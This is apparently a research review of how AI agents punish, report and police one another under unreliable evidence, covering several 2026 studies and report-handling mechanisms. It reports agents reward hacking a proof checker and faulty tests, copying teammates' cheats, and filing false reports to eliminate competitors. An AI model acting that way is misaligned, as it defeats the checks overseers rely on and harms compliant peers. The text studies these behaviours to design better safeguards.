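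*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) removes that bonus and has each agent learn for itself what a defection is. The observing agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would hurt the observer most in a given situation. If the other agent takes an action to which the network gives more than an equal share of probability (above 25% when there are four possible actions), the observer counts it as a defection. The penalty increases with the probability.

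The agent also adjusts how often it punishes each peer. It divides time into windows and checks whether the peer's defections have fallen from one window to the next. If they have not fallen, or have stayed close to their past average, it counts punishment in that window as ineffective, unless defections were already rare. The chance of punishing the next defection is

p = 1 − (ineffective windows)/(all windows after the first)

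If two of the last four windows were ineffective and no others count, the agent punishes half the defections it sees.

For a simple public goods game, Tang and colleagues work out when such punishment makes contributing pay. With n agents, an endowment of e, a multiplier of r and a penalty of δ from each peer, the condition is

er/n − e + (n − 1)δ > 0

With five agents, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, any penalty above 0.1 makes contributing more profitable than free riding. In the simulations, agents reached full cooperation at penalties of 0.3 or more for every punishment cost tested, but at 0.2 only when that cost was low. The 0.1 threshold assumes that all four peers punish every free rider and never punish a contributor. If they also punished 10% of contributors, it would rise to about 0.11.

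The method also works when agents see only part of their surroundings. An agent replaces the actions it cannot see with a placeholder and punishes only peers within view. Its information is incomplete but accurate, so the limited view mainly produces false negatives. The tests therefore do not show how the method performs when a record lists the wrong agent.

Tang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to test which parts matter. In a game where two agents collect coins, each coin gives 1 point to whoever takes it, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2. The agents' combined reward was 24.63 with the full method, 24.62 without the adjustment of how often to punish, and 0.01 without the network that identifies defections. Three other games gave similar results. Identifying defections accurately was essential, and adjusting how often to punish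 hardly affected combined reward. However, combined reward leaves out what agents give up to punish, which the adjustment is meant to reduce.

In the same coin game, a rival method that gives agents an extra reward for punishing in line with a group consensus led to an extreme case of mistaken punishment. Both agents ended up punishing every action and collected no coins, because the bonus for punishing had become their only source of reward. Such a bonus can make up for what agents lose by punishing, but it has to depend on whether the target really defected.

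The method of Tang and colleagues treats harm to the observer as defection, which could itself cause errors. Harm and defection coincide in many settings, but an agent can also lose out because a peer took its fair share or got to a resource first. An observer trained this way might punish a peer that broke no rule, even after seeing exactly what happened.

An observer that punishes less when punishment has no effect could also appear to be showing restraint. If a faulty log lists a compliant agent as defecting in about 10% of rounds, punishing that agent will not make the false entries less frequent. The observer will often judge its punishment ineffective and punish less, which spares the compliant agent. But the same rule also benefits a violator that defects in every round regardless of the penalty. After ten windows, the observer would punish only about 11% of that violator's defections.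 An experimenter who looked only at how punishment fell under the faulty log might conclude that the observer was trying to protect innocent agents, when it was only reducing punishment that seemed not to work.

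## How AI agents act on doubtful evidence of a violation

Literature searches found no experiment that varied how often AI agents were wrongly recorded as violators and measured how much their peers punished them. The closest studies, all from 2026, show agents withholding help from an accused peer, changing their own strategy after a false report, or raising an alarm. None of them combines a known error rate with a penalty that agents can choose to impose, so they are only indirect evidence of whether agents hold back from punishing when a violation is uncertain.

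### Withholding help after a bad report

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn about strangers only through gossip in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In their donation game, agents form random pairs of a donor and a recipient. The donor can give up c so that the recipient gains a larger amount b. Agents then switch roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and it posts a public message about it.

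A selfish agent will donate only if this affects how later partners treat it. Suppose donors help only agents that have never refused to donate. An agent that keeps donating pays c in one round and receives b in the next, while an agent that refuses saves c but receives nothing from then on. Donating pays if βb ≥ c, or

β ≥ c/b

where β is again the weight on the next round. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can then be an equilibrium, for example if recipients report truthfully. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the agents know which round is the last.

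Mistaken reports make the earlier deterrence condition stricter. If donors refuse an accused agent once and then forgive it, the penalty is worth βb and the condition becomes βb(d − f) ≥ c, where d is the chance that a refusal leads to a bad report and f is the chance that a donation does. With c = 1, b = 5 and β = 0.99, donating still pays as long as d exceeds f by about 20 percentage points, so gossip could be quite unreliable and still deter violations. But this assumes that nobody treats refusing an accused agent as a violation, and the accused agent is the one that reports the refusal.

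Zhu and colleagues told the agents to maximise their own long-term payoff in a game without a fixed end, and set β at 0.99. They ran each model five times, with and without gossip.

| Model | Type | Donations without gossip | Donations with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
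| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

The three lowest figures with gossip varied widely between runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points.

Leniency is easier to distinguish from thrift in this game than in games with costly punishment. Agents here punish by keeping their tokens, so thrift cannot explain a donation to an accused peer. A general habit of giving still could. GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time even without gossip, and some chat models donated often in games with a known last round, where a selfish agent has no reason to donate. Reasoning models mostly refused to donate in those games, so a donation from one of them to a peer with a bad report would be stronger evidence of leniency, though the model might also be protecting its own reputation.

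Most models praised donors in their messages. After a refusal, reasoning models mostly criticised the donor, while chat models mostly posted neutral comments. The recipient had seen the refusal, so a neutral comment cannot be due to doubt about the facts. But it works like a false negative for the other agents, because they never clearly learn of the violation. Some messages wrongly praised agents that had refused or criticised agents that had donated. Cooperation was high overall despite these errors, but Zhu and colleagues did not control how often the errors occurred.

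The experiment also included an agent that always refused to donate and never posted a message. The others donated to it less and less as its refusals accumulated. This gradual decline could mean that agents waited for several bad reports before refusing, or that the first donors to meet this agent had no reports to read.

In another test, two colluding agents always refused, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues say that capable agents checked public messages against their own experience and discounted the invented criticism. If no pair meets twice, a donor has never dealt with the peer it is judging, but it may know that the accuser lied about someone else. The gap in earnings does not show how often donors refused a compliant agent because of a false report, since the regular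 agents could earn more even if this happened often, as long as they refused the colluders more.

Finally, the researchers replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 for good or 0 for bad. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, and several models did worse than with messages even when the meaning was agreed. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the context that words provide. A witness needs words to explain that a donor refused because the recipient had a bad record, or to say that it is unsure what happened.

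### Reports that reverse what agents chose

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) controlled how many agents the record misrepresented. They used the Stag Hunt, a game that rewards cooperation only if enough players cooperate. In the main version, five agents each choose Stag or Hare. Stag earns 4 if at least three agents choose it and nothing otherwise, while Hare always earns 2. The agents speak in a fixed order, and each sees the public choices and one-sentence explanations of those who spoke before it.

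At the start of a run, the researchers picked some agents at random and then reversed every choice those agents made. If one of them chose Stag, the transcript showed Hare, along with a plausible explanation that the same model had written for the reversed choice. The researchers did not tell the agents that this could happen. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each run used five copies of the same model.

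| Agents reversed | Rounds in which at least three agents originally chose Stag | Rounds in which at least three public choices were Stag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse in the last column comes directly from the simulator reversing agents' choices. If all five agents choose Stag and the simulator reverses four of them, only one Stag remains. With four reversals, the group can succeed only if at least two of the reversed agents chose Hare. An observer who saw only the transcript would conclude that cooperation had broken down, even though most groups were still trying to cooperate.

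The agents' own choices changed much less, but agents whose choices were never reversed still chose Stag less often as reversals became more common. When there were many reversals, their choices fitted the public record better than they fitted what the others had originally chosen. Liu and colleagues also compared the agents with three simple rules. Each rule estimates from the public reports how likely the others are to choose Stag, and chooses Stag if the estimate is high enough. With these payoffs, the cut-off is about 39% if the others choose independently. The agents' choices agreed substantially with all three rules.

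If all five agents choose Stag and the simulator reverses four of those choices, only a fifth of the public choices are Stag, well below that cut-off. Agents that kept choosing Stag in such cases were not necessarily forgiving. The games lasted at most four rounds, and the first speaker in a game had no reports to go on, so many of these choices came before the agents had seen much evidence of defection. There were also no groups of five without reversals to compare with.

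The simulator also calculated payoffs from the reversed choices, so a report of Hare misstated the agent's decision but correctly stated its contribution to the group. The error is like a malfunction that turns a compliant agent's request into a withdrawal, rather than a log entry for a withdrawal that never happened. Choosing Hare in response is a sensible way for an agent to protect itself, and it is not aimed at the apparent defector. Because the agents had no reason to suspect an error, the experiment shows how errors spread among agents that trust the record, but not whether agents become lenient when they know the record is unreliable.

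### Checking a suspicion before voicing it

Agents can sometimes resolve a doubt by investigating. In a study by the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, some agents did this without being told to, according to a press report (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*).

One hundred agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems as if at a scientific conference. They shared a library of accepted proofs and could post on a public board, send private messages and report problems to a feedback channel. The researchers told them to write genuine proofs and warned them that the system would reject attempts to get around the checks. An accepted proof closed the problem to everyone else, so agents competed to be first.

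After the agents had properly solved 37 problems, one found a way to get invalid proofs accepted. The method spread in about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim the remaining 34 problems. About 9% of agents exploited it, and another 5% adopted it after first following the rules. About 24% objected, and the other 62% remained unaware of it.

One agent noticed something wrong in the shared library after losing a difficult problem to another agent. It warned its peers, filed reports and stopped working until somebody fixed the system. Another tested the weakness for itself, confirmed that invalid proofs could pass, and then posted a public warning and a formal report. Other agents began checking suspicious submissions more closely, and some argued that cheating agents should lose their credit and the problems should be reopened.

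A test like this removes most of the doubt that would call for restraint, because the proofs were in the library and any agent could check whether one was invalid before accusing anyone. Checking is much harder when the only trace of a withdrawal is a log entry. Kumari describes only a few agents in detail and does not report how many accusations were mistaken, so it is unclear how many objectors checked first or how reliable their checks were.

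Of the 100 agents, 62 did not know about the violations, so they could not have chosen to overlook them. Of the 38 that did know, 24 objected and 14 cheated. A count of complaints alone would show 76 silent agents, and a reader might assume they were all lenient or indifferent. One agent found the problem after losing to a competitor, which gave it a personal reason to look. Agents that were doing well may have had less reason to check.

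The agents could warn and report, but they could not remove a proof, reopen a problem, block another agent or impose a penalty. Nobody was monitoring the feedback channel in real time. An agent that calls for a penalty in these conditions commits itself to very little, and it might hesitate if its own decision would take away another agent's credit.

Emergence, a company that builds AI agents, claims that agents in one of its simulations accepted false information from other agents without verifying it and voted to "kill" one of their peers (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*). Barkley does not report what the false information was, which model the agents ran on or whether the target had broken any rule. The claim is therefore at most a reason to study how groups of agents act on unverified accusations.

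The simulation, Emergence World 2, placed identical groups of ten agents in separate towns. Barkley counts seven towns, while La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* counts eight, seven with a single model each and one with a mixture. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) also counts eight. It reports that on the tenth day the researchers posted a false notice in the town hall's name, announcing that human legislators were preparing to shut the town down, to see whether agents would verify the news before acting. La Nación reports that agents in the mixed town used the phrase "cold read" 1,472 times, to mean an independent check to settle a dispute. This count does not show how often they actually checked anything, and each model had only one town to itself.

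### Rejecting violations without penalising them

The DeepMind agents could not undo a violation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when a reviewer rejects violations but imposes no further penalty. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid's agents solved programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break their instructions by writing code designed to pass it.

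In Vaid's experiment, agents in a team shared a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then introduced an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of agents (59 of 172) still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record, even though that cheat was nearly always marked as rejected.

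The reviewer's false negative rate was under 1%, so weak detection cannot explain why so many agents cheated. The lack of a penalty might explain it, because rejection only cancels the gain from cheating. Honest agents also gained nothing in the standard version of the record, which listed their correct code as rejected because it failed the faulty test. Vaid offers another explanation, that a teammate's cheat gives agents a working method to copy. An agent might then copy the code without considering the consequences, in which case a penalty would have less effect than the deterrence condition predicts.

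A record of correct code being rejected resembles one with false positives. In an experiment that isolated the effect of such a record, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though they had not seen anyone cheat, and none cheated when the record was empty. This fits the earlier point that agents have less reason to comply if compliance does not protect them, although seeing the failures may also have alerted the agents to the faulty test.

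Warnings reduced cheating without penalising anybody. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 30% were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. But warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a violation. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the violation in the record was unmarked, and 82% if it was marked as accepted.

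The warnings named the faulty test and the rule, not a suspected agent. Such a warning cannot harm a compliant agent, so an agent could post one on evidence too weak to justify a penalty. However, the agents that posted warnings were honest agents that Vaid had planted in the networks, so those results show how agents respond to warnings but not how readily they issue them.

All the agents in the warning tests ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents running on such a model might report violations that other agents would copy, but here too they reported a defect in the test and did not have to judge a peer.

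### An experiment that would identify restraint

In a direct test, agent A would read a log entry that lists agent C as a violator, and could then penalise C. The experimenter would script the agents in C's role so that exactly 10% break the rule, tell A this figure, and vary only the share of compliant agents that the log wrongly lists as violators.

Earlier, A's threshold for punishing was (H + c)/(B + H), where B is the benefit of a correct penalty, H the harm of a mistaken one and c the cost. If punishment is free, the threshold becomes

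H/(B + H)

An agent that attaches no harm to mistakes then has a threshold of zero and should punish on any evidence at all. An agent that does care about them still needs the accused to be sufficiently likely to be guilty. With B = 10 and a punishment cost of either 2 or nothing, the two kinds of agent would behave as follows if the log lists every violator:

| Log's false positive rate | Chance the accused is guilty | H = 10, pays 2 | H = 10, free | H = 0, pays 2 | H = 0, free |
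|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |
| 1% | 92% | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |
| 10% | 53% | Holds back | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |
| 50% | 18% | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back | Punishes |

When punishment costs 2, neither agent punishes at an 18% chance of guilt, so an observer cannot tell whether an agent is avoiding the cost or trying not to punish the innocent. When punishment is free, only the agent that cares about mistakes still holds back. The chance of guilt below which an agent stops punishing also indicates how much it cares. If A punishes for free at 53% but not at 18%, it treats the harm of a mistaken penalty as between 0.2 and 1.1 times the benefit of a correct one.

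The version with costly punishment is still needed to show how much of the reluctance to punish comes from the cost. That share may be small, since *Outraged AI (2025)* argues that emotion outweighs cost when language models decide whether to punish unfair treatment of someone else. If so, making punishment free would change little, and something other than cost would probably explain why a model did not punish when a violation was unlikely.

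Some agents may care about mistakes but fail to work out how likely one is. A second set of trials would therefore state the probability of guilt directly, as 92%, 53% or 18%, instead of giving the error rate and the share of violators. If an agent punishes less at low probabilities only when the prompt states them, it is concerned about the innocent but bad at using an error rate. An agent that punishes as much at a stated 18% as at 92% gives little weight to mistakes.

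The opposite problem is an agent that becomes cautious whenever a prompt mentions errors, however rare they are. An experimenter could test for this by lowering the share of violators from 50% to 2% while keeping the log's 10% false positive rate and the wording of its description the same. The chance that a flagged agent is guilty would then fall from 91% to 17%. An agent that weighs the evidence would punish less at 2%, while one that reacts to the mention of errors would punish equally little in both cases.

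The trials with an accurate log are essential because some models, including most of those that Teo tested, do not aim their punishment at low contributors even when the records are accurate. If such a model punished less under a faulty log, it might be sparing compliant agents by accident. A should therefore also be able to punish agents that the log does not list, because punishing listed and unlisted agents alike would show that it is not using the log.

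For the reasons given earlier, the game should last one round, and only A should be able to punish. A's decision should also be private. Otherwise, concern for its reputation could distort the test by leading A to punish on weak evidence to look principled, or to hold back to look fair. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement (2025)* found that simulated agents punished 16 percentage points less often when nobody would learn of their decision.

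| Explanation for not punishing | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Punishes known violators, but punishes less as guilt becomes less likely, even when punishment is free and private |
| Saving tokens | Holds back when punishment is costly, but not when it is free |
| Leaving the cost to others | Punishes when no other agent can, but less when others can |
| Indifference to violations | Rarely punishes even a known violator for free |
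| Failure to use the error rate | Punishes equally at every error rate, but less when the prompt states a low probability of guilt |
| Reaction to any mention of errors | Punishes less under any faulty log, however likely guilt is |
| Concern for reputation or fear of reprisal | Changes its behaviour when the decision becomes private |

The experimenter could also test restraint more directly by telling A that an accurate audit will follow the game and refund any compliant agent that A penalised. The chance of a mistake would stay the same, but a mistake would do almost no lasting harm. A should then punish more if it was holding back to protect compliant agents, but not if it simply avoids acting under uncertainty.

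If A is prompted to earn as many tokens as possible, it has no reason either to punish or to hold back when punishment is free and the game ends after one round, so its choice would mean little. If A is prompted to punish violators, the test measures obedience, as in the simulations by Warnakulasuriya and colleagues. A neutral prompt would state the rule, the payoffs and the reliability of the log, and leave the decision to A.

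Experiments should record the size of penalties as well as their frequency, because AI agents that can choose the amount may impose smaller penalties rather than fewer, as the students in Hangzhou did. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that platforms, too, could respond to ambiguous evidence in proportion to its strength, which may reduce the harm from false positives but would weaken the incentive to comply.

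Such an experiment would be cheap. It would need about 80 independent decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in punishment from 80% of accusations to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating one prompt 80 times would not provide them, because a model may give nearly the same answer every time. The experimenter would need to vary the names, the story and the order of the information, and repeat the test on several models.

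## False reports and how to weigh the agents who make them

When agents can only report one another, a platform has to judge the accuser as well as the accused. An agent that reports a compliant peer may have made an honest mistake, or it may be trying to get a competitor removed. Punishing false reports harshly would discourage agents that target competitors, but it would also punish agents that were trying to help.

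An agent can report a genuine violation mainly because the violator is a rival, so a report's accuracy does not show why the agent made it. Ye and Steinhardt class such a report as abuse if the agent's written reasoning ties it to competition. Honest agents can also make accusations that others reject. Alechina and colleagues point out that sites such as Wikipedia have no precise definition of a violation, so agents may legitimately disagree about borderline cases.

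Several reports give a platform better evidence about an agent than one does. Suppose the platform's check rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports and 70% of an abuser's. One rejected report multiplies the odds that the reporter is an abuser by 14. If half of all agents are abusers, the probability rises to 93%. If only one agent in 100 is an abuser, it rises to 12%, and a second rejected report raises it to 66%. Ye and Steinhardt make half of the agents bad in every simulation, so quick penalties for false reporters may look safer in their simulations than they would be on a platform with few abusers.

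### Three competitive environments

In their first environment, marketing agents post advertisements on social media, and 64 simulated users each vote for one post per round. In the second, chatbots meet in random pairs to answer the same request, and whichever wins more votes from five simulated users earns a point. In the third, commercial fishers share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each can take up to 100 per round. The first two environments had 16, 32 or 64 agents, and the fishery had between 4 and 20. Simulations lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting with eight random seeds.

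Some of the bad agents were copies of a language model finetuned (trained further) on bad advice and insecure code. The good agents in those simulations were copies of the same model finetuned on good advice and secure code. None of this training material was related to the environments or to reporting. Other bad agents received one of three prompts. The mildest was an instruction to win at all costs, a stronger one included a hint that the agent could eliminate competitors, and the most explicit was an instruction to use reports to eliminate them.

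All agents could read the norms, an instruction that every agent was responsible for reporting violations, and a note that a reported agent might be banned. GPT-5 mini later read the transcripts and judged which agents had clearly violated a norm. A report counted as false if it accused an agent that GPT-5 mini had not flagged.

### Who files false reports, and why

At first, the platform removed every reported agent. In the social media and chatbot environments, the finetuned bad agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the good agents did. One wrote that it would report Agent 58 because its product "seems to be a direct competitor". The platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent reported mostly real violators, and more of the good agents survived.

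Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by what each agent stands to gain. The marketing agents compete for a fixed number of votes, so removing a compliant rival helps as much as removing an equally popular violator. In the fishery, the gain depends more on how much the removed agent catches. The fish stock can regrow by at most 225 per round, and a single agent that takes 100 uses nearly half of that. Removing one that takes 10 saves a tenth as many fish. A selfish agent therefore has good reason to report the heaviest fishers, who are also the most likely violators.

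Better evidence could also account for the fishers' accurate reports. Fishers see every other agent's catch, while marketing agents see only the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts from the previous round. Violators were also more common in the fishery, so even a random accusation would be right more often there. In the transcripts the researchers double-checked, the judge flagged 55% of fishers and 31% of marketing agents. However, it flagged 56% of the chatbots, and bad chatbots still filed many false reports.

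The bad agents' false report rate stayed about the same as the number of agents grew, which fits less well with careful calculation because removing a competitor gains each survivor less in a larger group. If 16 marketing agents share 64 votes equally, removing one gives each survivor about 0.27 more votes per round, but with 64 agents the gain is under 0.02. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that abuse may benefit an agent whenever it is available, or that current models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition.

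Prompted agents told only to win at all costs filed somewhat more false reports in the social media and chatbot environments. They came near the level of the finetuned agents only when given hints about abuse. In the fishery, even the mildest prompt led to so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

In early trials, the chatbots rarely thought about reporting, and good agents missed obvious violations. The researchers then told all chatbots to think about how to improve their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Pairing these instructions may have suggested reporting as a way to climb the leaderboard, although the good agents received them too. The researchers describe adding the instructions only for the chatbots, so they do not explain the marketing agents' false reports. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced the same pattern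 across the three environments.

### Mistakes by good agents

Ye and Steinhardt describe the good agents' false report rate as consistently low regardless of the number of agents, but they show it only in charts. Some of the reports counted as false may be correct, because the judge misses violations. GPT-5.4, the more expensive judge mentioned earlier, followed detailed instructions for each environment and flagged more agents in all three.

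| Environment | Agents flagged by the judge | Agents flagged by the expensive judge | Agents cleared by the judge but flagged by the expensive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 31% | 38% | 13% |
| Chatbot | 56% | 62% | 28% |
| Fishery | 55% | 70% | 37% |

The last column gives the share of agents cleared by the first judge that the expensive judge considered violators. If the expensive judge was right, more than a third of the cleared fishers had broken a norm, and a true report against any of them could count as false. The expensive judge can also be wrong, particularly about vague norms such as fishing sustainably.

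The comparison also shows that good and bad training did not neatly separate compliant agents from violators. If half of the 896 marketing agents were bad, as in the simulations, the first judge found no violation by at least 173 of those 448 bad agents. The same judge flagged more than half of the chatbots, so some good agents must have been violators. The chatbot norms require helpful and accurate answers, which a well-meaning agent can easily fail to give.

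### Five ways to handle a report

Under the mechanism Ye and Steinhardt call Naive, the platform removes every reported agent, so any agent can eliminate any other with one accusation. Under the Checked mechanism, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B first reads the norms, the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds and the reason for the report. The platform removes the accused only if this verifier finds a clear violation. But abusers lose nothing by filing a false report, so they can keep trying until the verifier makes a mistake. Each attempt also uses computing power.

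A platform would also have to decide whether to tell an agent that it has been accused. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that AI agents damaged their own correct work in up to 60% of runs after a false accusation. Some weaker models confessed to errors they had not made, so a platform could not treat a confession as proof.

Backfire also removes any agent whose report the verifier rejects. This limits abusers to one failed accusation, but it limits honest agents in the same way.

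RepVote keeps a record of how reliable each reporter has been. Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed and f the number it has rejected. The agent's reputation is

ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

The 2 and 3 come from a prior that counts every newcomer as having filed two valid reports and one false one, which gives it a reputation of 2/3, or 0.67. When an agent reports a peer, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to the peer's suspicion score. The verifier examines the peer only once this score reaches 0.67. The platform then updates the reputation of everyone who contributed to the score and resets the score. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a poor record must repeat its accusation or have other agents support it.

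An abuser can protect its reputation under RepVote by mixing false reports with valid ones. If a share p of its reports is false, its reputation tends towards 1 − p, so it can keep triggering checks alone as long as fewer than a third are false. EscRepVote makes this harder by increasing the weight of each additional false report. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3 false reports, the second as 6 and the third as 9, so that

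ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f))

| Reporter's record | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 valid, 2 false | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 4 valid, 1 false | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 6 valid, 1 false | 0.80 | 0.67 |

An agent with four valid reports and one false one has been right 80% of the time, but EscRepVote ranks it below a newcomer, and a single report from it no longer triggers a check. If the false report was an honest mistake, the platform has reduced the influence of a good reporter. The immediate effect is small, because the agent's report falls just 0.07 short of triggering a check, and a report from almost any other agent would make up the difference. The suspicion score also appears to carry over between rounds, so the agent could probably trigger a check by repeating its report in the next round.

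### Which mechanism removes the right agents

As a simulation proceeds, the platform removes a growing share of violators and also some compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed, then divide the area under the curve by the area that random removals would produce over the same range. A score of 1 is no better than chance. If the two shares grow in a fixed proportion, the score is the ratio between them, so a platform that has removed 30% of violators and 10% of compliant agents scores 3.

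| Mechanism | Social media, finetuned | Chatbot, finetuned | Fishery, finetuned | Chatbot, told to win at all costs | Chatbot, told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 2.18 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 5.07 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.87 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 3.35 | 1.62 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 3.93 | 1.83 |

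The table covers five of the twelve combinations of environment and bad agent. Checking reports beat the Naive mechanism in eleven combinations and tied at 0.92 in the fishery with agents told to abuse reports. EscRepVote came first in four combinations and second in seven. Backfire came first in five, all with agents whose prompts hinted at abuse or called for it, but it also had the worst score of all, 0.72 with finetuned chatbots.

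At 0.72, Backfire removed compliant agents more readily than violators. Ye and Steinhardt attribute its false positives to honest mistakes and verifier errors, and an agent that reports often is exposed to both. If the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of accurate reports, an honest agent that filed one report in each of 15 rounds would have a 54% chance of removal. A violator that never reported anyone would avoid this risk.

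The labels may also partly explain the low score. None of the written norms explicitly forbids false reports, so the judge may label an agent compliant if it files them but otherwise behaves well. When Backfire removes such an agent, the removal would then count as a false positive, even though the agent was abusing the reporting system.

EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report, so it cannot wrongly remove an honest reporter on that ground. However, violators sometimes stay longer, because the platform can remove them only when other agents report them. EscRepVote also used less computing power for checks than Checked in eight of the twelve combinations.

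Some of the differences between mechanisms could be due to chance. When the researchers tested other penalty factors, they also reran EscRepVote with the usual factor of 3, using four seeds instead of eight. Its score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 with finetuned marketing agents and fell from 3.93 to 3.13 with chatbots told to win at all costs. Many of the mechanisms differ by similar amounts, and the researchers give no margins of error. The evidence that checking beats instant removal is more convincing than the evidence for the exact ranking of the mechanisms that check.

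The scores also don't show how many violators remain. A platform that removed 3% of violators and 1% of compliant agents would score 3, the same as one that removed 30% and 10%, but would leave 97% of violators in place. A designer who mainly wants to stop violations would need to see both percentages.

### How long a mistake counts against a reporter

Under EscRepVote, an agent needs 6 valid reports to make up for one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three. Ye and Steinhardt calculate that an abuser who files 300 reports can make up to 100 of them false under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote, without ever falling below the starting reputation. If every false report counted three times but the penalty did not escalate, the limit would be 42.

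The paper also proves that under EscRepVote, the reputation of an agent that keeps filing any fixed share of false reports eventually falls to zero. It presents this as protection against abuse, but the result applies equally to honest agents. Suppose the verifier rejects 10% of an honest agent's reports, whether through the agent's mistakes or the verifier's. The agent's reputation would be 0.60 after 30 reports and 0.36 after 100. Under RepVote, it would still be 0.89 after 100. An abuser with half its reports rejected would fall to 0.04 after 30 reports, so EscRepVote still separates the two. But on a platform that runs for months, the most active honest reporters would gradually lose influence. Simulations of 15 rounds are too short to show this clearly.

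One remedy would be to count old mistakes less over time. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a system in which agents rate tools, services and one another, and the weight of each rating halves every three days. In simulations, agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad lost their reputation, regained some of it as the old ratings lost weight, and lost it again when others dealt with them. Discounting old reports in this way would give abusers a fresh start as well as careless but honest reporters.

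Chard and colleagues also found that an agent's reputation stops being informative if other agents stop dealing with that agent. When agents avoided all peers with low scores, those peers received no new ratings, and a measure of how well the system detected liars fell from 1.00 to 0.07. Reporters under EscRepVote could face a similar problem, since their reputations change only when a report leads to a check. An honest agent with a poor record can recover only by repeating its accusations or joining other agents' accusations.

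### Penalties that may silence honest agents

An agent that stands to lose something by making a false report needs to be surer before it accuses anyone. The earlier threshold for free punishment applies here too, with L, what the agent loses if its report fails, in place of the harm of a mistaken penalty. B is now what the agent gains if the platform removes a violator. If the verifier makes no mistakes, reporting pays when the probability of guilt is high enough:

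p > L/(B + L)

Under Checked, L is zero, so even a weak suspicion is worth reporting. Under Backfire, L is everything the agent would have earned in the remaining rounds. A marketing agent that expects 4 votes in each of 10 more rounds stands to lose 40 votes. Even if it valued removing a violator at 10 votes, it should report only when it is at least 80% sure. If the verifier also rejected 20% of accurate reports, the agent would gain nothing on average by reporting even a violation it was certain about.

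This caution would reduce false accusations, but the agent would be protecting itself rather than showing restraint. Under EscRepVote the agent would lose only influence over future checks, so agents that doubted their evidence would have less reason to keep quiet, and abusers would have less to fear.

Ye and Steinhardt do not test this trade-off directly. The reporting instructions they print mention that the accused may be banned, but not that a false report could harm the reporter. Agents see a list of banned agents, but not who reported whom or which reports the verifier confirmed. They would have to guess that Backfire or a reputation score existed. The results therefore mainly show how well each mechanism filters reports, and provide little evidence about whether its penalties deter abusers or silence honest agents. A simple test would be to tell some of the agents about the penalties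 and compare their reports with the others'.

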